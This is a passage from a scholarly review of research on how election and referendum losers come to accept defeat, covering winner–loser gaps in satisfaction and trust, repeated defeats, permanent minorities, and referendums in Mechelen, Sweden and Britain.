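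Some of these voters supported the former ruling Communist parties, and had lost both an election and the system that had kept their side in power. They supported democracy less than other voters did, and more experience of elections might not change that. Yet they had at least as much confidence in parliament, perhaps because their parties could use it to keep fighting for their cause.

Anderson and Mendes explain why losers in new democracies might be more likely to protest. Voters there cannot be sure when the next election will be held or under what rules, and the winners of the first elections often try to change the rules in their favor. The parties also tend to have very different ideas of what the country should become. Losing therefore matters more, and protest looks more worthwhile because the system can still change. After several elections and peaceful handovers, voters learn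 that one election doesn't decide everything. But losers in a new democracy might instead decide that politics is pointless and withdraw, in which case they would protest no more than winners.

Anderson and Mendes tested this with surveys that the International Social Survey Programme conducted in 17 countries around 1996. The surveys asked people whether they had joined a protest march or attended a protest meeting, and whether they would. Anderson and Mendes used the answers to score willingness to protest from 0 to 10, and the average score was 2.35. Losers scored 0.27 points higher than winners, or 0.17 points after adjustment for how left-wing or extreme people's views were.

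The difference was about 0.5 points in the newest democracies and shrank with each additional year of democracy. Anderson and Mendes write that it virtually disappears by the fiftieth year, which holds for their estimates that adjust for ideology, but these cover fewer countries. Their published coefficients for all 17 countries imply that about 0.2 points would remain by then.

The study compares countries at one point in time, so it cannot show that losers in any country learned to accept defeat. The five youngest democracies (Russia, Latvia, Slovenia, Hungary and the Czech Republic) were also all post-communist, which makes it hard to separate the effects of inexperience from those of communism. Willingness to protest is also compatible with losers' consent, because a loser can march against a government without disputing its right to govern. In the whole sample, 61 percent of people said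 they would attend a protest meeting.

### The rule of law and contented winners

Losing an election may lower satisfaction with democracy more in new democracies because their governments face fewer limits on their power. Dahlberg and Linde (2016) argue that how well a country's institutions work matters more for the winner–loser gap than which institutions it has. In European surveys, they found a narrower gap where elections worked well and where the government was impartial and followed the law.

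Their ratings help to separate age from quality. The eight post-communist countries they studied scored about the same as the established democracies for the conduct of elections (7.7 against 7.6), but lower for the rule of law (6.4 against 7.8). Losers in these countries could vote in elections as good as those in Western Europe, but had less protection from the winners. They may have minded losing because it was more dangerous, and if so, practice at losing would not have helped them much.

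The European evidence is divided, however. Martini and Quaranta, who used the same survey, found no significant effect of better government on the gap. The two studies covered different countries and years and measured good government differently, so it is hard to say which is right.

*Winning, Losing, and the Quality of Democracy* (Nadeau, Daoust and Dassonneville, 2023) used data from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems to examine 163 elections in 51 countries between 1996 and 2018. The gap in satisfaction between winners and losers was narrower in better democracies, both because losers were more satisfied and because winners were less satisfied with their victory.

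Dawson notes that Nadeau and colleagues compared winners and losers with people who had not voted. The finding about winners therefore does not mean that people in good democracies are unhappy when their party wins. Suppose that average satisfaction in a weak democracy is 0.40 among non-voters and 0.55 among winners, while in a strong democracy it is 0.55 and 0.62. Winners are more satisfied in the strong democracy, but their lead over non-voters is 0.07 instead of 0.15.

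A smaller gap in satisfaction between winners and losers may be healthy, because a wide gap can be a sign of weak restraint among winners as well as discontent among losers. Surveys in Africa show both.

### Changes of government in Africa

In *Critical Citizens and Submissive Subjects* (2009), the political scientist Devra Moehler analyzed more than 20,000 interviews conducted in 12 African countries between 1999 and 2001 for the Afrobarometer, a regular public opinion survey. Moehler counted people as winners if they felt close to a governing party, whether or not they had voted for it. Losers trusted political institutions less than winners did and were less likely to feel that voting mattered.

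Losers were also less willing than winners to accept the government's authority, an attitude close to losers' consent. On average, losers leaned toward rejecting it in every country where interviewers asked about it. Winners clearly accepted it only in Lesotho, Namibia and South Africa, so losing an election was not the only reason people rejected it.

Losers trusted the courts, independent media and elected legislatures less than winners did, but were more willing to defend them against manipulation by elected officials. Moehler had expected winners to be more willing. The finding suggests that losers' low trust was partly a judgment about how these institutions were working, and that losers still wanted them to survive.

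Moehler also checked whether the gap depended on a country's civil and political rights, its electoral system or observers' verdicts on its last election, and found no link. But with so few countries, she could have detected only a very strong link.

Moehler and Lindberg estimated the gap in each of 44 Afrobarometer surveys from 18 countries between 1999 and 2006, adjusting for factors such as education, poverty and interest in politics. They then compared the 44 gaps with four features of each country's latest election: whether power had changed hands, whether the vote was peaceful, whether the losing parties accepted the result, and whether it was free and fair.

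Only a change of power significantly reduced the gap in trust between winners and losers. On a scale from 0 to 3, winners trusted the police, courts, army and electoral commission 0.40 points more than losers did if the incumbents had stayed in office, but only 0.21 points more after a full change of government. The gap was also smaller on four other measures, including satisfaction with democracy and acceptance of the government's authority.

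Moehler and Lindberg think the gap narrows after a change of government because people keep some of their old opinions. The winners are former losers who are still somewhat skeptical of the institutions, and the losers are former winners who still think fairly well of them. Bäckström found that opinions in Europe were similarly slow to change just after changes of government.

If inertia is the reason a change of power narrows the gap, the effect should fade, and it seems to. Interviewers surveyed people in Cape Verde, Kenya, Mali and Senegal after a change of government and again about two years later, with no election in between. The gap had widened in all but Mali. In Ghana, the gap was wide before the change of power in 2000, narrower afterward, and wider again once the new government had won re-election. Changes of power at the election before last had no significant effect.

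The political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed treating a democracy as consolidated after power had changed hands twice. Moehler and Lindberg suspect that repeated changes are needed to keep the gap narrow, but no country in their data had two during the survey years. Part of the narrowing could also come from people switching to the new governing party, which would change who is in each group without changing anyone's opinion of the institutions. But they cite research showing that about 80 percent of Ghanaian voters have stable preferences.

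*Where Are the Sore Losers?* (Kerr, Kroenke and Wahman, 2024) avoids this problem with a panel survey of more than 1,300 Zambians, interviewed shortly before and after the 2021 election. President Edgar Lungu lost that election by a landslide and claimed fraud. Trust in elections rose among supporters of his party, though less than among opposition supporters. Kerr and colleagues argue that Zambians expected any manipulation to favor the incumbent, so his defeat suggested an honest count. This reasoning would not apply in countries where voters already expect honest elections.

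### How the gap has grown since 1995

If strong institutions narrow the gap, the gap should widen where institutions weaken. Democratic institutions have weakened in many countries since the 1990s, and Dawson examined whether the gap grew over the same period. The study combines 1.24 million responses from seven survey projects, covering 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024, and excludes countries in years when they did not qualify as democracies.

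Dawson used a two-step model. The first step takes each year separately and estimates

satisfaction = country average + g × W + adjustments

W is again 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and g is that year's gap. The model adjusts for age, gender, education and survey project. It also gives each country its own average, so it compares winners with losers in the same country, and having many Danish respondents in a year does not make that year's winners look more satisfied. This step produces 30 gaps, one for each year.

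The second step fits a straight line through the 30 yearly gaps to see whether they rise. The weight of each gap is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, so a gap with a standard error of 1 point counts nine times as much as one with a standard error of 3. Fitting the line to yearly gaps also keeps the huge number of respondents from making the trend look more certain than 30 years of data allow.

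The trend line for the gap rises by about 0.17 points a year, from 5.5 points in 1995 to 10.3 in 2024, on a 0–100 satisfaction scale. Estimates for single years are much less regular, with a gap of 1.3 points in 2001 and 14.5 in 2022. The line accounts for about a third of the variation between years.

The surveys cover different countries in different years, and the early years have few respondents, with only about 4,300 winners and losers in 1995. Dawson therefore repeated the analysis leaving out one survey project at a time, and with countries weighted by population. The gap grew in every version. One version is weaker evidence of growth because it treats democracies without surveys as having no gap. More democracies lacked surveys in the early years, so this lowers the early estimates and, as Dawson acknowledges, makes the growth look steeper.

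The way surveys identify winners makes a bigger difference. The gap grew by about 0.1 points a year in surveys that ask how people voted at the last election, and by about 0.3 in those that ask how they would vote now. People who become unhappy with the government will probably stop planning to vote for it, so asking about current voting intention partly sorts people by how contented they are. When winners are defined by their past vote, as is usual, the gap did grow, but probably by less than the headline figures.

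### Who became less satisfied

Dawson concludes that the gap grew mainly because losers became less satisfied, while winners' average satisfaction stayed fairly stable. Nonvoters also became less satisfied, and losers' answers came to resemble theirs.

In an alternative model in Dawson's appendix, which analyzes all the responses together, losers' satisfaction fell by about 0.5 points a year and winners' by about 0.3. Both models show losers falling further behind winners, but in this one winners also became less satisfied.

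Satisfaction declined among non-voters as well as losers. Losers were on average slightly more satisfied than non-voters, and this small lead shrank a little over the period, though not by a statistically significant amount. If losing had simply become more painful, losers should have fallen well behind non-voters. Much of the change may therefore be a general loss of satisfaction, from which having one's party in power gives some protection.

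### Weaker institutions or more polarization

Dawson tested two explanations for the growth. The first is that governments have weakened the courts, civil liberties and other safeguards that protect people who voted against them, so losing now has worse consequences. The second is that supporters of different parties have become more hostile to each other and react more strongly to election results.

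The test is a mediation analysis, the method Daoust and colleagues used to study the feeling of winning. It uses 892 gaps in satisfaction between winners and losers, one for each country and year with enough respondents. The measure of institutional quality is the electoral democracy index from V-Dem, a research project that rates the world's political systems. The index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, voting rights, and freedom of expression and association.

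Within countries, the index fell by slightly more than 0.001 a year, and a fall of 0.1 went with a gap 3.6 points wider. Multiplying these two rates gives about 0.045 points of growth in the gap a year, out of a total of 0.165. Declining institutions would therefore account for 27 percent of the growth (with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15 to 47 percent), or about 1.3 of the 4.8 points over the whole period.

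Dawson measured polarization with V-Dem's rating of how far a society is divided into hostile political camps. Polarization clearly rose, but the gap did not reliably widen in the countries and years where polarization rose most. Polarization's estimated share is 17 percent, with an interval from −14 to 57, so it is not statistically significant. But the interval includes the 27 percent estimated for institutions, so the data cannot show that polarization mattered less than institutions.

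A single rating for a whole country is also a poor measure of how individuals feel about other parties. A measure based on voters' own ratings of the parties gave no significant result either, but it was available for only 200 of the country-years. Earlier studies found a wider gap among polarized individuals, but Dawson suggests that those findings may partly reflect the strong feelings that follow an election, since most of the studies used post-election surveys.

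The 27 percent is a causal estimate only under strong assumptions:

- Nothing else that changed within countries affected both the index and the gap. An economic crisis could break this assumption by helping an authoritarian leader into office while also making the opposition's voters miserable.
- The decline in institutions widened the gap, and not the reverse. Very satisfied winners may be what allows a government to weaken the courts.
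- The two explanations are separate. If polarization helps governments attack institutions, some of the 27 percent is an indirect effect of polarization.

Even if all three assumptions hold, nearly three quarters of the growth remains unexplained.

### Countries that differ from the average

Countries vary widely around the average trend. Dawson compared changes in winners' and losers' satisfaction in 88 countries, and four of them show how little one can learn from the gap alone.

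| Country | Winners' satisfaction | Losers' satisfaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fell slightly more than losers' | Fell | Slightly narrower |
| South Korea | Rose | Rose about as much | Little change |
| Poland | Rose | Little change | Wider |
| United Kingdom | Little change | Fell | Wider |

The gap hardly grew in the United States or South Korea, although satisfaction fell among both winners and losers in the United States and rose among both in South Korea. In Britain, losers became less satisfied, which is the usual worry about a wider gap. In Poland, losers were about as satisfied as before, but winners became more satisfied. The winners' satisfaction may be the greater concern there, because a Polish government weakened the courts during part of this period. These trends are rough, particularly for countries with few surveys.

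Dawson found the largest increases in countries where governments seldom lost office. The meaning of "loser" varies from country to country. In Hungary, Turkey and South Africa, the losers were largely the same people in survey after survey, whereas in the United States the two sides regularly traded places. Because the surveys do not follow individuals, a widening gap in Hungary may reflect the effect of repeated defeat on the same voters, but it may also reflect discontented people gradually leaving the governing party and contented ones joining it.

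## Losing repeatedly and the chance of winning next time

Przeworski argues that losers consent because they may win later. If so, it should matter a great deal whether the same people keep losing. The argument requires defeats to be temporary, so majorities have to shift, with some of the people who win one vote losing another. Losers also have to know this, because a chance they don't believe in gives them no reason to accept a defeat.

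### Sixty against forty

If 100 people take ten votes that each end 60 to 40, and the same 40 people are always in the minority, those 40 lose all ten. If chance decides before each vote who is on which side, each person has a 40 percent chance of losing any given vote, and their chance of losing all ten is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. Real electorates fall in between, so the table adds a case in which 40 people are usually in the minority. In each vote, 32 of them lose, along with 8 of the other 60.

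| Who loses each vote | Average defeats for a member of the minority | Chance of losing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| The same 40 people | 10 | Certain |
| 32 of the usual 40, plus 8 others | 8 | About 1 in 9 |
| 40 people drawn afresh (no usual minority) | 4 | About 1 in 10,000 |

The vote totals are the same in all these cases. Every vote ends 60 to 40, and the 100 people suffer 400 individual defeats in total. In the middle case, eight out of nine members of the minority win at least once, though they may not consider two wins in ten votes much of a chance.

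A long losing streak can also be bad luck. If each voter in a country of 10 million had an even chance of being on the losing side in every vote, about 10,000 of them would lose ten votes in a row.

### Why majorities shift

Something other than chance has to move people between the winning and losing sides. Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, attributed this movement to the way a society's disagreements overlap. He compared pluralist theory, which sees politics as competition among many groups, with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences. Pluralists hold that democracies are stable when disagreements cut across each other, so that opponents on one issue are allies on another. Social choice theorists treat the same patterns as a source of instability, because one majority can overturn what another has just decided.

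Miller concluded that unstable decisions may help keep the political system stable, because nobody has to lose for good. Riker had described the same instability but stressed that it drives losers to look for new issues. Miller argued that it also gives them a reason to follow the rules.

Suppose two issues each divide people 60 to 40. If opinions on one are unrelated to opinions on the other, 36 percent of people win on both, 48 percent win on one, and 16 percent lose on both. If both issues divide people along the same line, 60 percent win on both and 40 percent lose on both. Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that with three issues, it is possible that nobody is in the majority on every one. But shifting majorities don't always spread victories evenly. In one of Miller's examples, five people vote on three issues, and two of them win every time while the other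 three win once each.

In *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, Miller (1992) proved part of the argument. He defined a permanent loser as someone who is on the losing side in every vote between two of the available options. If such a person exists, the majority's preferences are exactly the reverse of theirs. Because each person ranks the options consistently from best to worst, the reverse ranking is also consistent, so the majority cannot prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Where majority preferences do form such a cycle, nobody is a permanent loser. In contrast, if a society is divided into two camps, each united behind a ranking that reverses the other's, everyone in the smaller camp is a permanent loser.

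Grofman and Uhlaner (1985), in *Metapreferences and the Reasons for Stability in Social Choice*, note that political scientists almost never observe such circles. This makes the proof less important in practice but doesn't weaken the argument, because people can take turns at winning without circles. If the options run from left to right and the majority favors the center, far-left voters are on the winning side whenever the center defeats the right. They are not permanent losers by Miller's definition, though this may not console them if their own party never governs.

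Grofman and Uhlaner also distinguish accepting a particular outcome from accepting the rule that produced it. People may accept a result but refuse to use the rule again, or support the rule but protest one use of it. Miller's claim is about acceptance of the rule. In their view, only what people do after a decision can show whether they accept it, so the claim needs evidence about how losers react.

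### Majorities that do not shift

Lijphart argued that groups "continually denied access to power" gradually withdraw their support from the political system. Northern Ireland is the classic example. Protestants made up about two thirds of the population, and the Ulster Unionist Party, which they supported, formed every government from 1921 to 1972. That year, Britain took over the region's administration amid violent conflict.

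Guinier, in *The Tyranny of the Majority*, a talk from 1994, described a case from her work as a civil rights lawyer. In Phillips County, Arkansas, Black residents were 53 percent of the population but 44 percent of the people who voted. No Black candidate had won a county-wide election in the twentieth century. If no candidate won a majority, the rules required a runoff two weeks later. A Black candidate could finish first in the initial vote when white voters divided their support among several white candidates, but white voters then united behind the remaining white candidate in the runoff.

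One Black candidate, Sam Whitfield, led the first round with about 44 percent. He testified that the white candidate who came third had called him the best qualified and agreed with him on the issues. But the man, a farmer married to a schoolteacher, said he could not support Whitfield publicly and stay in the county. Majorities shift only if people are free to change sides, and here social pressure prevented it. Guinier's side lost the case, and the runoff rule stayed in place.

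Drawing on James Madison, Guinier argues more broadly in *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power* that the risk of losing restrains the winners, because a majority that may be in the minority next time has a selfish reason to treat its opponents well. She calls this the golden rule, or the principle of reciprocity. Alternation in power therefore supports winners' restraint as well as losers' consent, and a permanent minority loses the benefit of both.

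Guinier adds that winner-take-all districts also rely on the assumption that people who lose in one district have like-minded representatives from another. This assumption fails if the same group is outnumbered in every district.

### Two defeats in a row

Anderson and colleagues found in their 2005 book that a second consecutive defeat lowered voters' satisfaction with democracy further. Trust declined only after the second defeat. But the researchers did not follow the same individuals over time, so they had to assume that voters stayed with the same party from one election to the next.

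Two later studies used people's recollections of how they had voted in the last two elections. *Satisfaction with Democracy and the Winner/Loser Debate* (2012) and Chu, Chang and Wu's *Consenting to Lose or Expecting to Win?* (2014) both found that people who had lost twice were the least satisfied. Their results differed for people who had won once. In the 2012 study, the latest result mattered most, while Chu and colleagues found that the order made no difference. Both studies relied on memories of votes cast up to six years earlier, and people who twice chose a losing party may have been dissatisfied before either defeat.

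Kern and Kölln (2022) avoided most of these problems by using the Dutch panel that Erhardt also analyzed. The same people answered its questions every December, so Kern and Kölln could compare the 2006 election with the 2010 election, and the 2010 election with the 2012 one. About 1,000 people voted in all three, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Repeated electoral defeats have negative effects on political trust*.

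For both pairs of elections, Kern and Kölln compared two-time losers with people who had won and then lost, and with people who had lost and then won. They defined losing in two ways, by whether a voter's party was in opposition and by whether its vote share had fallen. They measured satisfaction with democracy and trust in six institutions, such as parliament and the police. In all, they ran 16 tests.

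Losing twice did not lower satisfaction with democracy more than losing once in any of eight tests. Trust did decline in one comparison, where two-time losers lost trust relative to people who had just won, in both periods and by both definitions. Three of the four estimates lie between 2.1 and 4.5 percent of the full range of changes in trust among the respondents, and the fourth is 7.1 percent. These percentages make the effect look smaller than it was, since 7.1 percent equals more than 0.4 standard deviations. But this largest estimate is also the least reliable, because the two groups' trust had begun to diverge before the 2010 election.

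This comparison is between people who lost the latest election and people who won it, so it includes the ordinary effect of losing. Testing whether a second defeat reduces trust further requires comparing two-time losers with people who lost only the latest election. In the first period, these two groups did not differ significantly in trust. In the second, trust changed more favorably among two-time losers.

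That surprising result depended on voters for the Freedom Party, who had won in 2010, lost in 2012 and already distrusted politicians. When Kern and Kölln left them out, two-time losers did no better by either definition and significantly worse by the vote-share definition. The panel therefore provides stronger evidence that a recent victory raises trust than that the effects of repeated defeats add up.

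Kern and Kölln suggest that trust declined but satisfaction did not because trust involves expectations about the future, whereas people base their satisfaction on past performance. Kölln also told the university that Dutch opposition parties have a lot of influence, which may keep their voters satisfied. Random error could be another reason. The survey measured satisfaction with only one question, and a single answer contains a lot of random error, so a small effect is harder to detect than with an index of six answers.

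### Three mock referendums in Ireland

Two defeats may be too few to make people lose hope. Kern, Marien and Muradova tested the effect of three defeats in an online experiment in Ireland in early 2019. They asked 2,146 people to vote in three mock referendums, on shortening the wait for a divorce, lowering the voting age, and removing a passage about women's life within the home from the constitution. After each vote, participants learned whether a majority of several thousand others had agreed with them. The researchers had invented these results and assigned them at random, which produced eight sequences of wins and losses with between 249 and 288 people in each.

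After the first vote, losers' willingness to accept and comply with the decision was 1.79 points lower than winners' on a scale from 1 to 7. Among people who lost the third vote, acceptance was lower for those who had lost one earlier vote than for those who had lost neither, and the drop was twice as large for those who had lost both. Satisfaction with using referendums to make decisions also declined with each defeat.

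Opinions of the political system changed much less. The table shows how far they moved between the start of the survey and the end.

| Votes lost | Satisfaction with democracy (0–10) | Trust in politicians and institutions (0–40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.47 | +0.26 |
| One | +0.61 | +0.13 |
| Two | +0.42 | −0.06 |
| Three | +0.21 | −0.41 |

Only people who lost all three votes differed significantly from those who had won every time. Their satisfaction rose by 0.26 points less (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.50), and the change in their trust was 0.70 points less favorable (0.15 to 1.24). Both effects are about a tenth of a standard deviation or less. Even three-time losers became more satisfied during the experiment.

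Kern, Marien and Muradova conclude that support for the system starts to weaken with the third defeat. They acknowledge another possible explanation: three-time losers were the only participants who never won, and a single victory may be enough to convince people that they have a fair chance. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the second is closer to Miller's argument that what matters is that nobody loses every time.

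Losing may affect these opinions by making the process seem less fair. Every participant went through the same procedure, yet people rated it as less fair with each vote they lost. People who lost three times were four times as frustrated as those who won every vote, and the more frustrated people were, the less fair they considered the process. Those who considered it less fair were less willing to accept its results. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it cannot show which opinion caused the other.

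Some participants may have correctly suspected that the results were invented. In a 2017 poll, only 16 percent of Irish respondents wanted to lower the voting age to 16, and in the real referendum of May 2019, 82 percent of voters approved the change to the divorce law. Anyone told that a majority had voted the other way had grounds to doubt the count. Part of the decline in perceived fairness could therefore come from this suspicion, which people who lose honest votes would not share.

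The Irish study found that repeated defeats lowered satisfaction with democracy. The Dutch study did not, but it covered only two defeats, and two defeats had no significant effect on satisfaction in Ireland either. The results do differ on trust, which was lower among Dutch two-time losers than among recent winners but did not change significantly after two defeats in Ireland. The Dutch election had put parties in office that these voters had not chosen, and the trust index included trust in the government, whereas the Irish votes did not change who governed.

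The conditions also differed in ways that could affect the results in either direction. The Irish defeats came minutes apart, so each was fresh in people's minds when the next happened, but nothing was at stake. Dutch voters lost real power but had years to get used to it, and their parties kept some influence in parliament. Losers of a referendum have no equivalent of opposition seats, and the result may settle the issue for a generation.

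### Minorities that cannot expect to win

Neither study included people who could never expect to win. The Dutch and Irish losers had no reason to think they would always be outnumbered, but an ethnic or regional minority may have good reason to think so if people vote by group. Its members could then predict the next result from a census. If they judged the process unfair after a defeat, they would be doing more than saving face, because they would have no chance even if the votes were counted honestly.

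In the earlier example from Przeworski's model, losers with an even chance of winning the next election complied because they could expect a total of 4.8, while a revolt was worth 4.5. A group that gets the loser's share of 0.3 in every term can expect only 3, and would need 0.45 per term to do as well as by revolting. Without alternation, compliance is worthwhile only if there are limits on what the winners take, such as rights that no majority can override. A small minority may still comply without consenting, because it would lose a fight.

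A regional minority can also become a majority somewhere if its region governs itself, which restores part of what Guinier says winner-take-all districts assume. For minorities scattered across a country, who cannot form a majority this way, Guinier recommends cumulative voting in *Tests of Political Fairness*. Each voter gets as many votes as there are seats and can give several to one candidate. Suppose 440 of 1,000 voters belong to a minority and there are five seats. The minority has 2,200 votes and can give 1,100 to each of two candidates. To keep one of them out, the majority would need more than 1,100 votes for each of four candidates, or over 4,400 in all, but it has only 2,800. The minority therefore wins two seats, where winner-take-all rules might have given it none.

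The majority would still have three seats and could outvote the other two on everything. Boston Review's *The Tyranny of the Majority*, a review of Guinier's book, notes that a fair chance to have one's policies adopted doesn't mean that they will be. Seats help a permanent minority most if the majority is divided and needs its votes. Only about 5 percent of Finns speak Swedish as their first language, but the Swedish People's Party, which represents many of them, was in every Finnish government from 1979 to 2015. The minority in Phillips County was much larger, but the majority there did not divide when it mattered.

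Guinier also discusses supermajority rules, which require more than a simple majority for a decision. They protect only minorities large enough to block a decision. If three parties have 40, 35 and 25 percent of the seats, any two can pass a law by simple majority, so the smallest can bargain with both of the others. If a law needs two thirds, the two largest parties are the only pair that can pass it, so they don't need the smallest. Such rules can also protect a group that dominates another. In the United States, southern senators used the two-thirds requirement for ending debate to block civil rights bills for decades, at the expense of Black citizens, who were a minority.

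## Losing a referendum

In Przeworski's account, election losers comply with the result because they expect another chance to win, but a national referendum often gives them none. Van der Eijk and Rose's *Winner-loser effects in contentious constitutional referenda* gives several reasons why people may take a referendum defeat harder than an election defeat. Many voters like more than one party, so someone whose first choice loses an election may still see their second choice in government. A referendum usually has two options, and the losers get the one they rejected. Election losers have often won before and can hope to win again, but countries seldom repeat a referendum, and its result may last for decades.

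The losing side in a referendum also wins no seats. A party that loses an election can spend the next term questioning ministers and trading votes in parliament, whereas a referendum campaign usually disbands and its voters go back to supporting different parties. In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, about four in ten Conservative voters chose to remain, and their party then carried out the decision to leave. Researchers who study referendums define winners as people who voted for the winning option, whichever party they support.

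Theorists disagree about how losing a referendum affects losers' consent. Advocates of direct democracy expect losers to accept a referendum result more readily than a decision by politicians, because they had a say on the question itself. Theorists of procedural fairness, who study how people judge the way authorities reach decisions, hold that a fair process can make people more willing to accept a result they dislike. Others argue that people care mainly about the result. If so, a vote between two options leaves losers worse off than a decision by parliament, where bargaining might have won them something.

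Average support for the political system cannot settle this disagreement. Winners outnumber losers among voters, so the average can rise even if support among losers does not.

### A traffic plan in Mechelen

In 2015 the Belgian city of Mechelen wanted to stop drivers from cutting through the neighborhood of Nekkerspoel on their way to the center. Some residents feared that the plan would restrict their own movements. The city let them draft an alternative, which was closer to the existing arrangement, and promised to carry out whichever plan won a referendum. About 2,000 of the 7,700 eligible residents voted, and 63 percent chose the alternative.

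Marien and Kern (2017), in *The Winner Takes It All*, surveyed residents in the month before the vote and again in the three months after it. They also surveyed a similar neighborhood of the same city that had no referendum, to identify changes in opinion unrelated to the vote. The two samples totaled 1,049 respondents. The table shows how much more the opinions of winners and losers improved than those of Nekkerspoel residents who did not vote.

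| | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with local policy (1–5) | +0.27 | −0.04 |
| Trust in local authorities (0–10) | +0.49 | +0.36 |
| How democratically the city is governed (0–10) | +1.07 | −0.02 |

All three differences are statistically significant for winners, and none is for losers. The results were similar when Marien and Kern used the other neighborhood as the comparison. They conclude that the referendum raised winners' support for local government and did not lower losers' support. The pattern is less clear for trust, where losers gained almost three quarters as much as winners. The sample included only about 95 losers, too few to tell a moderate gain from none.

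Respondents' opinions of the referendum's fairness and of how much influence they had did not explain the winners' gains. Those opinions seem to have depended on the result. Winners rated the referendum's fairness at 5.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, and everyone else rated it 4.3.

### Procedure and outcome

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) ran 28 experiments in Sweden to compare the two influences directly. In most of them, participants read about a proposal, such as banning religious symbols in local schools, and said which outcome they wanted. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision (citizens in a referendum, elected politicians or expert officials) and what the decision was. Participants rated how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. In nine experiments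 the decisions were real, and high school classes each received about $290 to give to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party.

A referendum can make people more willing to accept a decision by making it seem fairer, but this effect may be small. In the last experiment, 1,001 Swedish adults considered a local ban on begging. On scales from 0 to 1, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.12 compared with a decision by the local council, and each full point of perceived fairness went with 0.47 more acceptance, which implies a gain in acceptance of 0.06 through fairness. The referendum also lowered acceptance by 0.03 in ways unrelated to fairness, and its total effect was about 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Getting the outcome they wanted raised people's acceptance by 0.42, of which 0.12 came from winners considering the procedure fairer.

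Fifteen of the experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by politicians or experts. The direct vote significantly raised acceptance in six of them, and a favorable outcome did so in all fifteen. Esaiasson and colleagues also found no evidence that believing the procedure was fair helped losers more than winners, although the main benefit of fair procedures, according to procedural fairness theory, is that they make losing easier to accept.

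In one experiment relevant to second referendums, the experimenters favored the losing side in some classes by making everyone vote again. Students in those classes were less willing to accept the decision, by 0.14 on the same scale. Of the twelve experiments that varied how a single procedure worked, such as whether the ballot was secret, this was the only one with a significant effect on acceptance. Most of the other procedures were normal in a democracy, so the experiments do not show that people would accept a rigged decision just as readily. Esaiasson and colleagues add that fair procedures may still build trust in the authorities over the long term.

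People's opinions of referendums also depend on what they expect to get from them. Werner (2019), in *If I'll win it, I want it*, argues that support for holding a referendum varies considerably with the proposal, partly for this reason. Brummel, in *‘You Can’t Always Get What You Want’*, analyzed surveys from five referendums in Bavaria, Finland and the Netherlands. Losers' support for using referendums fell in nearly all five, though it generally remained fairly high. In Mechelen, losers thought no worse of the local government after the vote. Losers may blame the referendum process rather than the politicians who let them vote.

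### Margin, turnout and the status quo

Losers also judge a result by how convincing it was. Arnesen (2019) describes an experiment in Norway that varied the turnout, majority and outcome of referendums on membership of the European Union. Depending on the combination, the share of people who thought the government should follow the result ranged from a quarter to nearly everyone. Losers were much less willing than winners to see the result as a mandate at any level of turnout, and it took a larger majority to persuade them.

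In experiments with 17,956 people in six European countries, Arnesen and co-researchers found in *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule* that people need more convincing to accept a change they oppose than to accept that a change they wanted will not happen. *Beyond the Ballot* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar bias toward the status quo in seven countries, as well as a fear of false majorities, where voters may not represent the whole public.

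In the Brexit referendum, a narrow majority approved a large change. Leave won 52 percent of the vote on a turnout of 72 percent, so about 37 percent of the electorate voted for it. If the remaining 28 percent had voted and split 55 to 45 for Remain, Remain would have narrowly won. More than 4.1 million people signed a petition for a second referendum under rules that required a 60 percent majority or a 75 percent turnout. A Leave supporter had started the petition before the vote, when he expected his side to lose.

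In Mechelen the majority was clear, and the winning plan was close to what residents already had. The losers there missed out on an improvement they had hoped for, while British Remain voters lost their existing EU membership. This may partly explain why the two groups reacted differently.

### Britain after the vote

Van der Eijk and Rose used the British Election Study's internet panel, in which 13,115 people said how fairly they expected the referendum to be conducted and, after the vote, how fairly they thought it had been. The table shows their average answers on a scale from 1 (fairly) to 5 (unfairly).

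| | Before the vote | Just after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain voters | 2.72 | 3.64 | +0.92 |
| Leave voters | 3.54 | 2.78 | −0.76 |

Leave voters were the more suspicious side before they won, and the two sides then almost exactly swapped positions. Across the whole panel the change was invisible, since 44 percent considered the referendum fair both before and after. The gap between the sides moved by 1.67 points, about 42 percent of the distance between the ends of the scale. (Van der Eijk and Rose report 33 percent because they divide by the five points on the scale, not the four steps between them.)

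Everyone who voted either won or lost, so there was no unaffected group of voters for comparison. But the effect was largest, at 2.59 points, among people who had said beforehand that they would feel very happy or very unhappy if Britain left, and fell to 0.50 among those who had said they were indifferent. An unrelated event during those weeks would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

Satisfaction with democracy moved in the same directions. Converted to the 0-to-1 scale, it fell by about 0.10 among Remain voters and rose by about 0.06 among Leave voters. In most election panels, losers' satisfaction holds steady or rises a little, so an absolute fall of this size is unusual. It is slightly larger than the fall among National voters in New Zealand in 2017.

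For comparison, van der Eijk and Rose estimated that Britain's 2017 general election had an effect of 0.63 points on perceived fairness, less than half as large. But the Conservatives, whose voters they counted as winners, unexpectedly lost their majority and Labour gained seats, so many people on both sides may not have been sure who had won. An election with a clear winner would probably have had a larger effect.

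### Whether the losers came round

The effect on perceived fairness grew from 1.67 points just after the referendum to 2.18 after five months and 2.36 after ten. By then, the government was beginning to decide what leaving would involve, and reports had appeared that campaigners had broken spending limits, so people had more than the result to react to. Van der Eijk and Rose could not separate losers' resentment from reasonable doubts about how the campaigns had behaved.

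The referendum also gave people new political loyalties. In *Divided by the Vote*, Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley studied how Leave and Remain became social identities and the two camps grew hostile to each other, much like supporters of rival parties. People who see themselves as Remainers have a reason to keep disputing the result long after the campaign. Years later, more than half of Remain voters still thought the decision to leave had not come from a fair democratic process.

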